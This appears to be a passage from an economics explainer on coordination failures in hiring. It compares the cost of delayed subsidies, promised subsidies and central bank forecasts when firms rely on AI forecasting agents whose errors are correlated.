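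In the hiring game, delaying a subsidy makes it more expensive because more firms cut jobs in the meantime. When 600 of the thousand firms have cut jobs, hiring earns 5.2 and cutting earns 5.4, so a subsidy of just over 0.2 for each firm that hires would be enough to start a recovery. When all thousand have cut, a firm earns 2 by hiring alone and 5 by cutting, so the subsidy has to be above 3, about 15 times as large.

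A promise made in advance could cost much less. When the share p of other firms that hire is below 3/7, a firm that hires earns 3 − 7p less than one that cuts. A government could promise to pay any firm that hires slightly more than this difference. If firms and their agents believed the promise, all of them would hire, and the government would pay nothing. But if customers' underlying demand had fallen, the government could end up paying for workers with nothing to do.

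Clear official guidance might work fastest, because agents can read a central bank's forecast as soon as it appears. In the earlier example of a public signal, with r at 0.5, an AI forecast that was 6% too low made firms' average action 4% too low. If the central bank also publishes a correct forecast that firms consider equally precise, they divide most of their weight between the two public forecasts, and their average action is 2.4% too low.

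A central bank that used the same AI model as the firms could also repeat their mistake and make it worse. Firms would treat the two matching forecasts as separate evidence, and their average action would be 4.8% too low. Central banks that publish forecasts to guide firms' agents therefore have their own reason to keep economists and data sources that don't depend on the same models.
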